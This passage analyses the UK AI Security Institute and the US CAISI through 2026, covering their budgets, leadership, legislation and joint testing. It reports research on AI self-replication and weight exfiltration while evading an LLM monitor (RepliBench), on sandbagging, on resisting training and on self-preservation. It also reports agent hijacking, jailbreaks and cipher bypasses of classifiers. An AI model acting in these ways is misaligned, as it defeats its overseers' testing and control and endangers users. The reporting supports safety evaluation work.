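Others were relieved that the institute had survived at all. Only four months earlier, observers had expected it to disappear. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", with support from both parties and from industry. This was a fair description of the testing programme, but it left out the institute's new international role.

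### AISI's research on loss of control and alignment

After its renaming, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its programme in *Our Research Agenda*, which listed six areas of risk: cyberattacks, science that could also be used to make weapons, crime, autonomous systems, society's resilience to the spread of AI, and AI's influence on people. The institute still used the word "safety", describing itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

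The work on autonomous systems deals with loss of control, meaning that an AI system takes harmful action without effective human oversight. AISI divides the problem into alignment and control. Alignment means giving a system aims that fit human values, so that it does not try to cause a catastrophe. Control means restrictions and monitoring that would stop it even if it tried. Researchers first use techniques from the nuclear and aviation industries to map how control could fail. They then break each dangerous ability into smaller ones and build a test for each, often with imitation websites and networks.

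AISI's main example in 2025 was RepliBench, a set of tests published that April to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The tests cover four stages: obtaining money and computing power, copying out the model's weights, installing them on another computer and staying there. One task required the system to smuggle out a model's weights while completing a legitimate job, without another language model noticing. The researchers tested five models on 20 families of tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions.

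AISI concluded that none of the five models was a credible threat at the time. They could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long. A model that succeeds at most of the stages may still be unable to complete them all in sequence, because a single failure can end the attempt. Simulated networks may also be easier or harder than real ones. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are more out of date than the test's design.

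AISI also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It was particularly concerned about models that misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch, models that wait to misbehave until a date when testing should have finished, and models that recognise a test and underperform. Any of these would undermine pre-deployment testing, including the tests for hacking and biological weapons that both governments regard as security work. To detect sandbagging, the institute was comparing methods that use only a model's behaviour and written reasoning with methods that measure activity inside the model.

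AISI also planned experiments that concerned alignment more directly. These would test whether a model could resist training by avoiding the behaviour its trainers meant to reward, and whether it could sabotage safety research it was asked to do. They would also measure how often models try to preserve themselves or get around controls when they have the chance.

In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers working on these problems. Its partners included the Canadian AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund is larger than CAISI's annual appropriation from Congress, and Lutnick's department had not listed alignment among CAISI's tasks.

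### Inspect and the Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's most widely useful product may be its testing software, Inspect. It supplies the parts that most tests share, such as the loop that runs an agent's commands. Differences in that loop can change a model's score considerably, so results are easier to compare when evaluators use the same code. CAISI was still using the British software a year after its renaming, when it ran its 2026 tests of DeepSeek with Inspect's built-in agent.

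In December 2025 AISI published the first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It found that models completed "apprentice" hacking tasks about half the time on average, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete a task that would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. In the joint test of autumn 2024, no model had completed the tasks meant for a practitioner with three years' experience. AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined, though getting around those against biological misuse took much more effort in some of the newer systems.

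The report also covered models' success at self-replication tasks and people's use of chatbots for emotional support. Its results are averages, so they are of limited use to someone deciding whether to trust a particular company's model. A government that wants to know how quickly the dangers are growing would learn more from a series of results from the same testers than from a single pre-release report.

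### CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, as his January order had required, and gave CAISI much of the work of preparing the government for advanced AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, combined these tasks with those Lutnick had set and sorted them into four groups: bringing technical experts into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring the latest models, and sharing the findings with agencies, companies and other countries. The tasks included testing Chinese models, looking for backdoors and helping to set up a centre through which banks, utilities and others could warn each other of AI-enabled attacks.

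The plan says what agencies "should" do, so it is not legally binding. It also came with too little money. IFP estimated in 2026 that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all of its readiness tasks, or $26 million for a minimal version, but it had only about $15 million. The minimal version would run basic tests for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and backdoors, but could not help the Pentagon's research agency with work on interpretability (how models arrive at their answers) and control. IFP wants a larger CAISI, and its estimate depends on its own assumptions about salaries and staff numbers, but different assumptions would not close the gap.

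The institute's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after it was renamed CAISI, and both companies let it test their systems in 2025. It needed no agreement to test Chinese models with public weights, because anyone can download and run them. This is partly why its most detailed publications concern a Chinese company.

### Two institutes test DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. The Action Plan had called for research on Chinese frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

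The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker gives an agent malicious instructions to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow these instructions, and in a simulated environment they sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

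These warnings are useful to a business choosing a model, but Lutnick used them to advertise American products. He said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese developer, so the results could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, but when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published that result too, which suggests that its staff were not simply choosing results to suit the secretary.

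The second evaluation, CAISI (2026), is the more informative about method. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It then combined the results with a technique that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is

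1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI scaled ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a given task, Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times DeepSeek's odds of success, and GPT-5.5 had about twelve times DeepSeek's odds. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier.

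By DeepSeek's own figures it was only about two months behind, and the choice of tests seems to explain most of the difference between its estimate and CAISI's. DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a well-known public set of science questions, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. A developer can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and questions from them may end up in its training data. These are less likely to raise scores on a test that nobody outside CAISI has seen, so CAISI's estimate deserves more weight. But it combines five fields, counted equally, into one number, which can hide large differences between them.

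The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same DeepSeek model in 2026 and reported a smaller gap. According to its home page, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an open model whose weights are also public, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap between leading open and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The two estimates are compatible because the institutes measured different things. AISI measured hacking alone, while CAISI combined it with software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI wanted to know how far China was behind the United States, which matters for export controls and commercial competition. AISI wanted to know how long a dangerous ability stays in the hands of companies that can monitor its use. AISI's comparison is more useful to someone protecting a hospital's computers,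 because users can remove many of a model's safeguards once its weights are public, whichever country it comes from. A strong open model from an American company would narrow the gap AISI measured and widen the one CAISI measured.

### Staff, money and legal basis

The table gives the latest figures for each institute up to November 2026.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | About 30 employees in January 2025 |
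| Annual budget | Roughly $80 million, inferred from the American figure | $10 million from Congress for 2026; about $15 million with a federal technology loan |
| Legal basis | Set up by ministers without a statute; part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Set up by the Commerce Department within NIST; a House committee approved a bill to put it into law in June 2026 |
| Remit | Serious risks from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of control, and ways to reduce them | Tests for national security risks, voluntary standards, comparison with foreign AI, American interests abroad |
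| Published output | Research papers, Inspect, trends report | Evaluations of DeepSeek and technical guidance; had stopped publishing its research by November 2026 |

The British budget is an estimate from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that puts CAISI's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives the same $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI and $1.85 billion for the whole agency. IFP's higher total includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

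IFP also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. Absolute spending is a better guide to what each institute can do, because testing a model costs about the same in Washington as in London. Britain is far ahead by that measure too, and has built the larger testing body even though American companies make most of the models.

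Many in Washington supported spending more. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The president's budget for 2027 asked for $27 million. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had sponsored a similar one in the previous Congress. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

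The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST then took over as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By November the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

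British officials also reorganised their institute, but with less disruption. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department that had housed the AI Security Institute. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In September the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped down from that post for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's stated mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it says it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks.

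Both institutes moved closer to the head of government in 2026. Burnham announced the British change publicly. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. The British arrangement carries some of the same risk, because AISI has no statute protecting its independence and now sits beside the officials who promote AI across government. The risk is more serious in Washington because CAISI has stopped publishing, so outsiders cannot check whether its findings have changed.

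### Do both institutes address only security risks?

Rachovitsa argued in November 2025 that Britain had turned away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities, and that both institutes "now focus only on security risks". She defines AI security as protecting AI models, systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious people. AI safety covers all risks to systems, society and individuals, whether intended or not.

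AISI's research on loss of control does not fit this claim. A model that copies itself, hides its abilities from testers or sabotages research is dangerous without any outside attacker, so this work counts as safety under Rachovitsa's definition. It was also a substantial part of the programme, with its own research team, a published set of tests and a £15 million fund. The institute's work on biological weapons does not quite match her definition of security either, since a terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice is not attacking the chatbot. British ministers use "security" more broadly, to mean protection from any danger serious enough to threaten the country.

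She has better evidence on social questions. AISI did drop bias, and she found that it had removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" from its public material and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". Such changes in vocabulary can affect which researchers apply for jobs and which projects they propose. But she also thought the research agenda left little room for societal resilience and human influence, which are two of its six areas. AISI planned to study overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs and emotional attachment to chatbots, and it later published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*.

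When the Cabinet Office announced Leung's new role in September 2026, it referred several times to her work on "AI safety and security". The claim that Britain and the United States were erasing the language of safety "altogether" was therefore also too strong.

The claim is closer to the truth for CAISI, but still not entirely accurate. CAISI's official list of dangers covers security risks, and it published nothing comparable to AISI's work on loss of control. But much of its DeepSeek evaluation concerned prices, popularity and political messages, which have more to do with commercial and diplomatic rivalry than with security. The Action Plan also gave CAISI a role in research on controlling AI systems, which it lacked the money to take up. Both governments narrowed their institutes' remits, but only AISI kept a large part of the original safety agenda.

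### Joint work after the renamings

The two institutes worked with the same companies despite their different remits. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how both institutes had tested its systems.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and websites for its user. Its testers could combine the flaws with a hijacking attack to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where that person had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI tested the safeguards that should stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI gave AISI's testers access that ordinary users don't have, including versions of the models with some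 protections removed, so that they could find faults in one layer of defence without first defeating the others.

Anthropic let both institutes test its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for dangerous material. AISI also mentions in its research agenda that it tested early versions. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, such as disguising a harmful request with a cipher, and Anthropic said it had changed the design of its safeguards in response.

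These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in showing that they cooperate and fix what testers find. They are less complete than the institutes' own report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they describe specific flaws, and the testing was more useful to the developers than a general score because it showed what to repair. It also suited both institutes' remits, since hijacking and biological misuse count as "demonstrable" risks in the US and as serious security risks in the UK.

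NIST also lists a joint exercise by AISI and CAISI under their new names, and AISI's research agenda lists the US government first among the foreign partners with which it shares findings. The technical partnership therefore survived a change of president, the disagreement over the institutes' purpose and both renamings. It came under serious threat only in autumn 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from British testers.

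## Delayed British legislation and American deregulation, 2025 to mid-2026

AISI still depended on developers' goodwill in 2026 because the Labour government had not passed the law on frontier AI that it promised before the 2024 election. Ministers postponed the bill several times, and in December 2025 the technology secretary said she did not expect a general AI bill in the next session of Parliament. The United States had no such law either, and Trump spent much of 2025 trying to stop states from making their own. Press reports linked the British delay to fear of annoying his administration, which plausibly explains the first postponement but fits the later ones less well.

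### Labour's bill and its postponements

Labour originally planned a narrow law. The leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models, and the bill would have made that commitment legally binding. According to Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, one of its main aims was to make companies submit frontier models for government evaluation before releasing them. Ministers also intended to give AISI a statutory basis. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said on 26 July 2024 that the government remained committed to AI legislation, a statement that PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) later cited to his successor. In November 2024 Kyle said he would bring in the law over the coming year.

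A British government that wants a complicated new law normally publishes proposals for consultation, drafts a bill and announces it in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. A session usually lasts about a year, so a bill left out of one King's Speech often has to wait for the next.

The first reported delay came in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. Anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer, because they wanted to please the new administration. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* also attributed the repeated delays to fears of an American backlash. The technology department said instead that it was still refining its proposals so that they would encourage innovation and investment, and that it would hold a public consultation "in due course". Lord Vallance, the science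 minister, had told the House of Lords much the same on 10 February, although he agreed that the matter was urgent (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Vallance faced closer questioning the next day, when Vance was speaking in Paris. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025) records Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, asking him whether Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order had affected the drafting of the UK's AI bill. "There is no Bill at the moment," Vallance replied, almost seven months after the King's Speech. He said there were only discussions about what a bill might contain, and did not say whether the repeal had influenced them.

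He also said the law would apply only to frontier AI, because existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. He warned that governments which over-regulate a fast-moving technology "kill" it, but added that missing a danger would also be a problem. When the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked about divergence from the European Union, he said it was "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely bespoke rules, and that Britain was working with both the EU and the United States to find opportunities to harmonise.

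In April Vallance described a bill aimed at artificial general intelligence (usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and superintelligence (AI that would far exceed them). Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, concluded that ministers were reserving the law for more advanced systems than people had expected. If so, the law might not have covered any model then on sale. But Vallance had already described frontier models in February as steps towards general intelligence, so the April description may have been more a change of emphasis than of policy.

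Kyle postponed the bill again in June, this time by at least a year. He wanted a broader law that covered copyright as well as safety, according to Tech Monitor's summary of another Guardian report. Ministers had spent months arguing with peers and the creative industries over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission. Combining the two subjects gave Kyle a way to settle that dispute. It also tied compulsory testing, which had few organised opponents in Britain, to one of the country's most contentious questions in technology policy.

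The House of Lords debated the subject again on 21 July (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Vallance said that officials were preparing the consultation and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". Viscount Colville, an independent peer, said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the safety documentation it had promised. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting safety testing on a statutory basis. Vallance answered by describing AISI's voluntary work with companies, which did not address Colville's example of a company failing to keep a voluntary commitment.

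Starmer replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall in September. In November a minister told the Lords that he could not confirm when any bill would be introduced (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). On 3 December Kendall told MPs that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the session due to start in mid-2026. She preferred specific laws on problems such as children's safety online (Hersey, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, 2025). At the same hearing she named economic growth as her first priority (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). She also said that officials had found gaps in how the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful internet content, applied to chatbots, and that she would legislate to close them if necessary.

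CIPR's *December AI policy update* (2025), citing Politico, reported that instead of passing an AI bill, the government would use the Online Safety Act against harms from AI, amend a criminal justice bill to deal with AI-generated images of child abuse, and continue AISI's work. None of this would oblige a developer to hand over a model for testing. Later that month, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended the approach in a written answer on Parallel Parliament, saying that data protection, competition and equality law already applied to AI and that the government would act where they were not enough. Those laws can be used against a bank whose lending software discriminates, but they do not make anyone responsible for checking, before release, whether a model can help design a pathogen.

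The consultation did not appear that winter. In February 2026 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who had introduced his own AI bill, complained of a "wait and see" approach (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). In June peers were still debating what a bill might contain, and one proposed that a committee of both Houses examine it first (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July Onwurah asked Kendall for her main achievements. Kendall listed a £500 million fund for British AI companies, a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, a ban on social media for under-16s, and her work for women in technology, but did not mention a law on frontier AI (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, opening exchange).

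The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed during Starmer's last months as prime minister, so officials had apparently not entirely abandoned the original idea before then. Burnham broke up Kendall's department in July. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government, and *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) found in September that some parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. The reorganisation came too late to explain two years of delay, though it can't have helped anyone who wanted to revive the bill.

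### American deregulation and the AI Action Plan

Trump had little federal regulation of frontier AI to remove. Once he had repealed Biden's order, federal law imposed almost no obligations specific to frontier models on developers. The administration kept some of Biden's policy on the government's own use of AI. Two budget office memoranda required agencies to manage risks and keep people in charge of "high-impact" systems. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* found their language similar to Biden's. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI fakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains.

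America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set the general direction. Trump's advisers organised it around faster innovation, more data centres and power stations, and exports of American technology to allies. They told agencies to look for federal rules that held AI back, and NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. But they also recommended the safety research and testing in which CAISI was to take part, and better screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. On paper, the plan had much in common with AISI's research programme, but it put no duties on the companies.

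The plan also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funding, and avoid funding states whose burdensome rules might waste the money, although it accepted that states could pass "prudent" laws. Congress had already rejected a much broader attempt to limit state AI laws.

### Pre-emption

American states can regulate most business within their borders unless federal law prevents them. The constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so it overrides a state law if Congress says so expressly, if Congress has regulated the field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, or if nobody can comply with both laws at once. Federal agencies can sometimes override state law with their own rules, but only by using powers that Congress has given them, and the president cannot override it alone.

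Supporters of pre-emption argue that fifty sets of AI rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that a large state such as California can in practice set policy for the whole country. These usual arguments for a single national standard are less persuasive when the federal government proposes no standard, because pre-emption then removes state rules without replacing them. Most of the dispute in 2025 was about whether pre-emption should come with a federal standard.

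In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. New Statesman (2025) noted that the bill offered no broad federal rules in their place. Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it, but on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Republican governors and state lawmakers had opposed the ban, as had children's safety campaigners. House Republican leaders tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill but failed to win enough support.

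Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. The Commerce Department was to identify state laws it considered too onerous, and states with such laws risked losing some of their broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress that would leave state child-safety rules in place.

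According to the German Marshall Fund, the task force could argue in court that a state was unconstitutionally regulating commerce between states, that existing federal rules already overrode the state's law, or that the law violated companies' right to free speech by forcing them to alter truthful outputs or disclose information. All three arguments are doubtful against a law that only makes large developers publish their safety plans. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states, which suggests that a law's effects elsewhere are not enough to make it unconstitutional. There was also hardly any federal regulation of frontier AI for a state law to conflict with. The free speech argument is probably the strongest, since courts limit what governments can compel companies to say.

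Many lawyers therefore expected challenges to the order itself. It could still deter states, because a legislature might drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of federal money. It did not deter California or New York, however. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's governor signed a similar one within days of Trump's order. Such bills also had support in both parties. Of the nine that the German Marshall Fund counted across the country, Republicans had proposed four and Democrats four, and one had sponsors from both parties.

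By mid-2026 neither Britain nor the United States had a national statute on frontier AI safety. The British government had a large majority in the House of Commons and could probably have passed one, but it kept changing its mind about what the law should cover and then lost interest. In the United States, the president did not want one for most of this period, and Congress could not agree even on whether to stop the states from regulating AI. California and other states had begun to legislate. Britain has no equivalent of these states, so when ministers did not act, developers faced no British rules on frontier safety.

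### Trade and the Technology Prosperity Deal

American pressure on British technology rules came mainly through trade policy. On 21 February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. He named Britain's digital services tax as one of several to investigate and ordered officials to examine whether policies in Britain and the European Union led American companies to restrict free speech. In May the two governments agreed the outline of the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade arrangement that reduced some of Trump's new tariffs on British goods, while Britain kept its digital services tax.

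The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It is a memorandum of understanding, not a treaty, and covers AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. On AI, they agreed to run joint research programmes in science and medicine and to cooperate on computing infrastructure and exports. They also promised to develop the partnership between AISI and CAISI by improving measurement methods, studying the most advanced models and exchanging staff. Much of this repeated the institutes' memorandum of April 2024, with more emphasis on standards. The deal still helped AISI because it committed the Trump administration to a partnership that the Biden administration had started.

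The deal did not require Britain to abandon its AI bill. It was not legally binding, and it was to take effect only as the governments made progress on the Economic Prosperity Deal. This condition let Washington hold up cooperation on technology over disagreements about other matters.

In December 2025, British and American newspapers reported that the United States had suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal. Unnamed officials described growing frustration with Britain's position in wider trade talks, including on food standards and the digital services tax. The British government replied that the two sides were still talking. The deal's formal status has been unclear since then. The suspension did not by itself cancel the investments that American companies had announced around the state visit, which the government valued at £31 billion. The two countries' AI institutes had also worked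 together for more than a year without the deal.

The table sets out the main British rules to which American officials objected in 2025.

| British rule | What it does | American objection | Does it regulate frontier AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | Takes 2% of the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces | Falls mostly on American companies | No |
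| Online Safety Act | Makes platforms remove illegal content and protect children | Restricts speech and burdens American companies | No, though it covers some chatbots |
| Investigatory Powers Act | Let ministers order Apple to give access to encrypted data | Could expose Americans' private data | No |
| Food and product standards | Keep out some American goods, such as chlorine-washed chicken | Act as barriers to trade | No |

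None of these rules makes a developer submit a model for testing before release. Britain had no law on frontier AI for Washington to complain about, but ministers had good reason to expect a complaint if they passed one. Trump had objected to rules that fell mainly on American companies, as compulsory testing would have done, and CAISI's new remit included opposing such rules abroad.

### Did ministers wait for Washington?

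No minister has confirmed on the record that the government delayed the bill to please the Trump administration. The only direct evidence comes from anonymous Labour sources who spoke to the Guardian in February 2025, and later accounts add little to it. Jackson cited the Guardian's report, and Computing probably relied on it too. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* linked the delay to a wish to avoid tariffs, but attributed that explanation to the media. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) said it suspected that a "Washington effect" explained the missing legislation. Senior Labour MPs did take the possibility seriously: Onwurah said in March 2025 that her committee had asked Vallance whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk lay behind the delay.

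Vallance's evidence to her committee comes closest to linking the British delay to American deregulation. A minister who thinks bespoke national rules are pointless and wants to harmonise with the United States has a reason to wait when the United States has just repealed its own. He repeated in July that AI was a global issue to be dealt with alongside American and European colleagues. But this does not show that Britain was trying to please Trump. A government might want compatible rules because companies sell the same model everywhere, and Vallance mentioned the EU, which did have a law, as often as the United States.

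British politics explains a good part of the delay. Labour had already softened its manifesto promise in July 2024, when Biden was still president. The copyright dispute then gave ministers a reason to start again with a broader bill, and Kendall arrived with other priorities. Marina Jirotka and Keri Grieman, who study responsible computing, wrote in the New Statesman that the hesitation seemed to come from "fear of hobbling a potential cash cow". Voters were clearly not holding the bill back. YouGov polling reported in City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* found that nearly four in five people wanted a British AI regulator and that 90% supported approval before developers train frontier models, though support would presumably have been lower if the questions had mentioned costs.

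Britain also kept the rules that Washington had actually objected to. It kept the digital services tax, continued to enforce the Online Safety Act and planned further restrictions on social media companies, most of them American. This makes it less likely that ministers delayed the AI bill mainly to placate Trump. The most likely explanation is that they defended laws that already had strong domestic support or raised money, and saw no reason to start another argument over a bill that few voters had heard of.

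The timing of the last stage is hard to reconcile with a policy of following Washington. By May 2026 the White House had dropped its light-touch approach and was exploring standards for AI, according to Olson (2026) in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*. A British government waiting for American permission could have acted then, but its work on compulsory testing lapsed at about that time. Fear of Washington probably contributed to the first postponement in early 2025, when the tariff threat was new and ministers had no draft to defend. By 2026 the bill seems to have lacked enough support inside the government.

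### Investment, influence and lost leverage

Ministers could cite large American investments, but these do not show that investors came because Britain had no law on frontier AI. Microsoft announced $30 billion of spending in Britain around the state visit, and Google announced £5 billion. Kendall told MPs in December 2025 that Britain had attracted more venture capital for AI and technology that year than France, Germany and Switzerland combined. But Switzerland, which is outside the EU, had no such law either, and Britain had led Europe in venture capital for years. Companies that build data centres tend to care more about electricity, planning permission and customers. A duty to let AISI test a few frontier models would have cost most investors nothing.

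The argument about influence is stronger. Vallance told the committee in February 2025 that the big companies' desire to work with the institute was an important signal. Companies often share more with a partner than with a regulator, and AISI had obtained versions of models with some of their protections removed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described Britain as less cautious than the EU, more willing than the United States to address risks, and a leader in coordinating work on AI safety. Britain had reached this position without a statute. In December 2025, according to CIPR, Imogen Stead and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that Britain could use AISI's reputation to influence other governments and AI developers.

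Against this, Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) argued that hesitation would leave the EU's AI Act as the default standard for companies working across borders. Britain certainly had less to offer in negotiations about rules when it had none of its own. Access to models was the more serious problem, because AISI's expertise was valuable only as long as developers chose to grant that access. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over access among the main gaps in British policy.

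A British statute could have made testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company could still have released its model elsewhere first, and the American government might have retaliated with tariffs. The law would have been easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, which does much of its research in London. For the other American developers, its main value would have been to change the consequences of refusing. Unlike a company with only a voluntary agreement, one with a legal duty to let AISI test its model could have told the American government that withholding the model would mean breaking British law or giving up the British market.

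The argument about leverage therefore seems stronger than the one about investment, and it is compatible with the one about influence. The original plan would not have stopped AISI from working as closely with companies as before, and several companies had publicly supported government testing. Labour could probably have passed the narrow version most easily in its first few months in office, before Trump could object and before ministers attached the bill to copyright.

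## The network of institutes and the summits after Paris

The international network of AI institutes kept meeting after the Paris summit, and the United States stayed in it. But the American institute took no part in the network's next two joint tests, and in December 2025 the members removed the word "safety" from the network's name. The British and American governments disagreed more openly than their institutes did. Britain supported a United Nations panel on AI that the United States voted against, and helped run an international safety report that the United States declined to back. The institutes kept cooperating partly because they turned to a less sensitive subject, how to run a good test.

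### Joint tests without the United States

The network published its second joint exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States was the only one of the ten members that did not take part, although it had run the first exercise with Britain and Singapore three months earlier. Preparations must have begun while Biden was still president, so its absence may not have been a decision by Trump's officials.

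The same nine members ran a larger exercise on AI agents, which the network published at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led one set of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's AISI led another on hacking.

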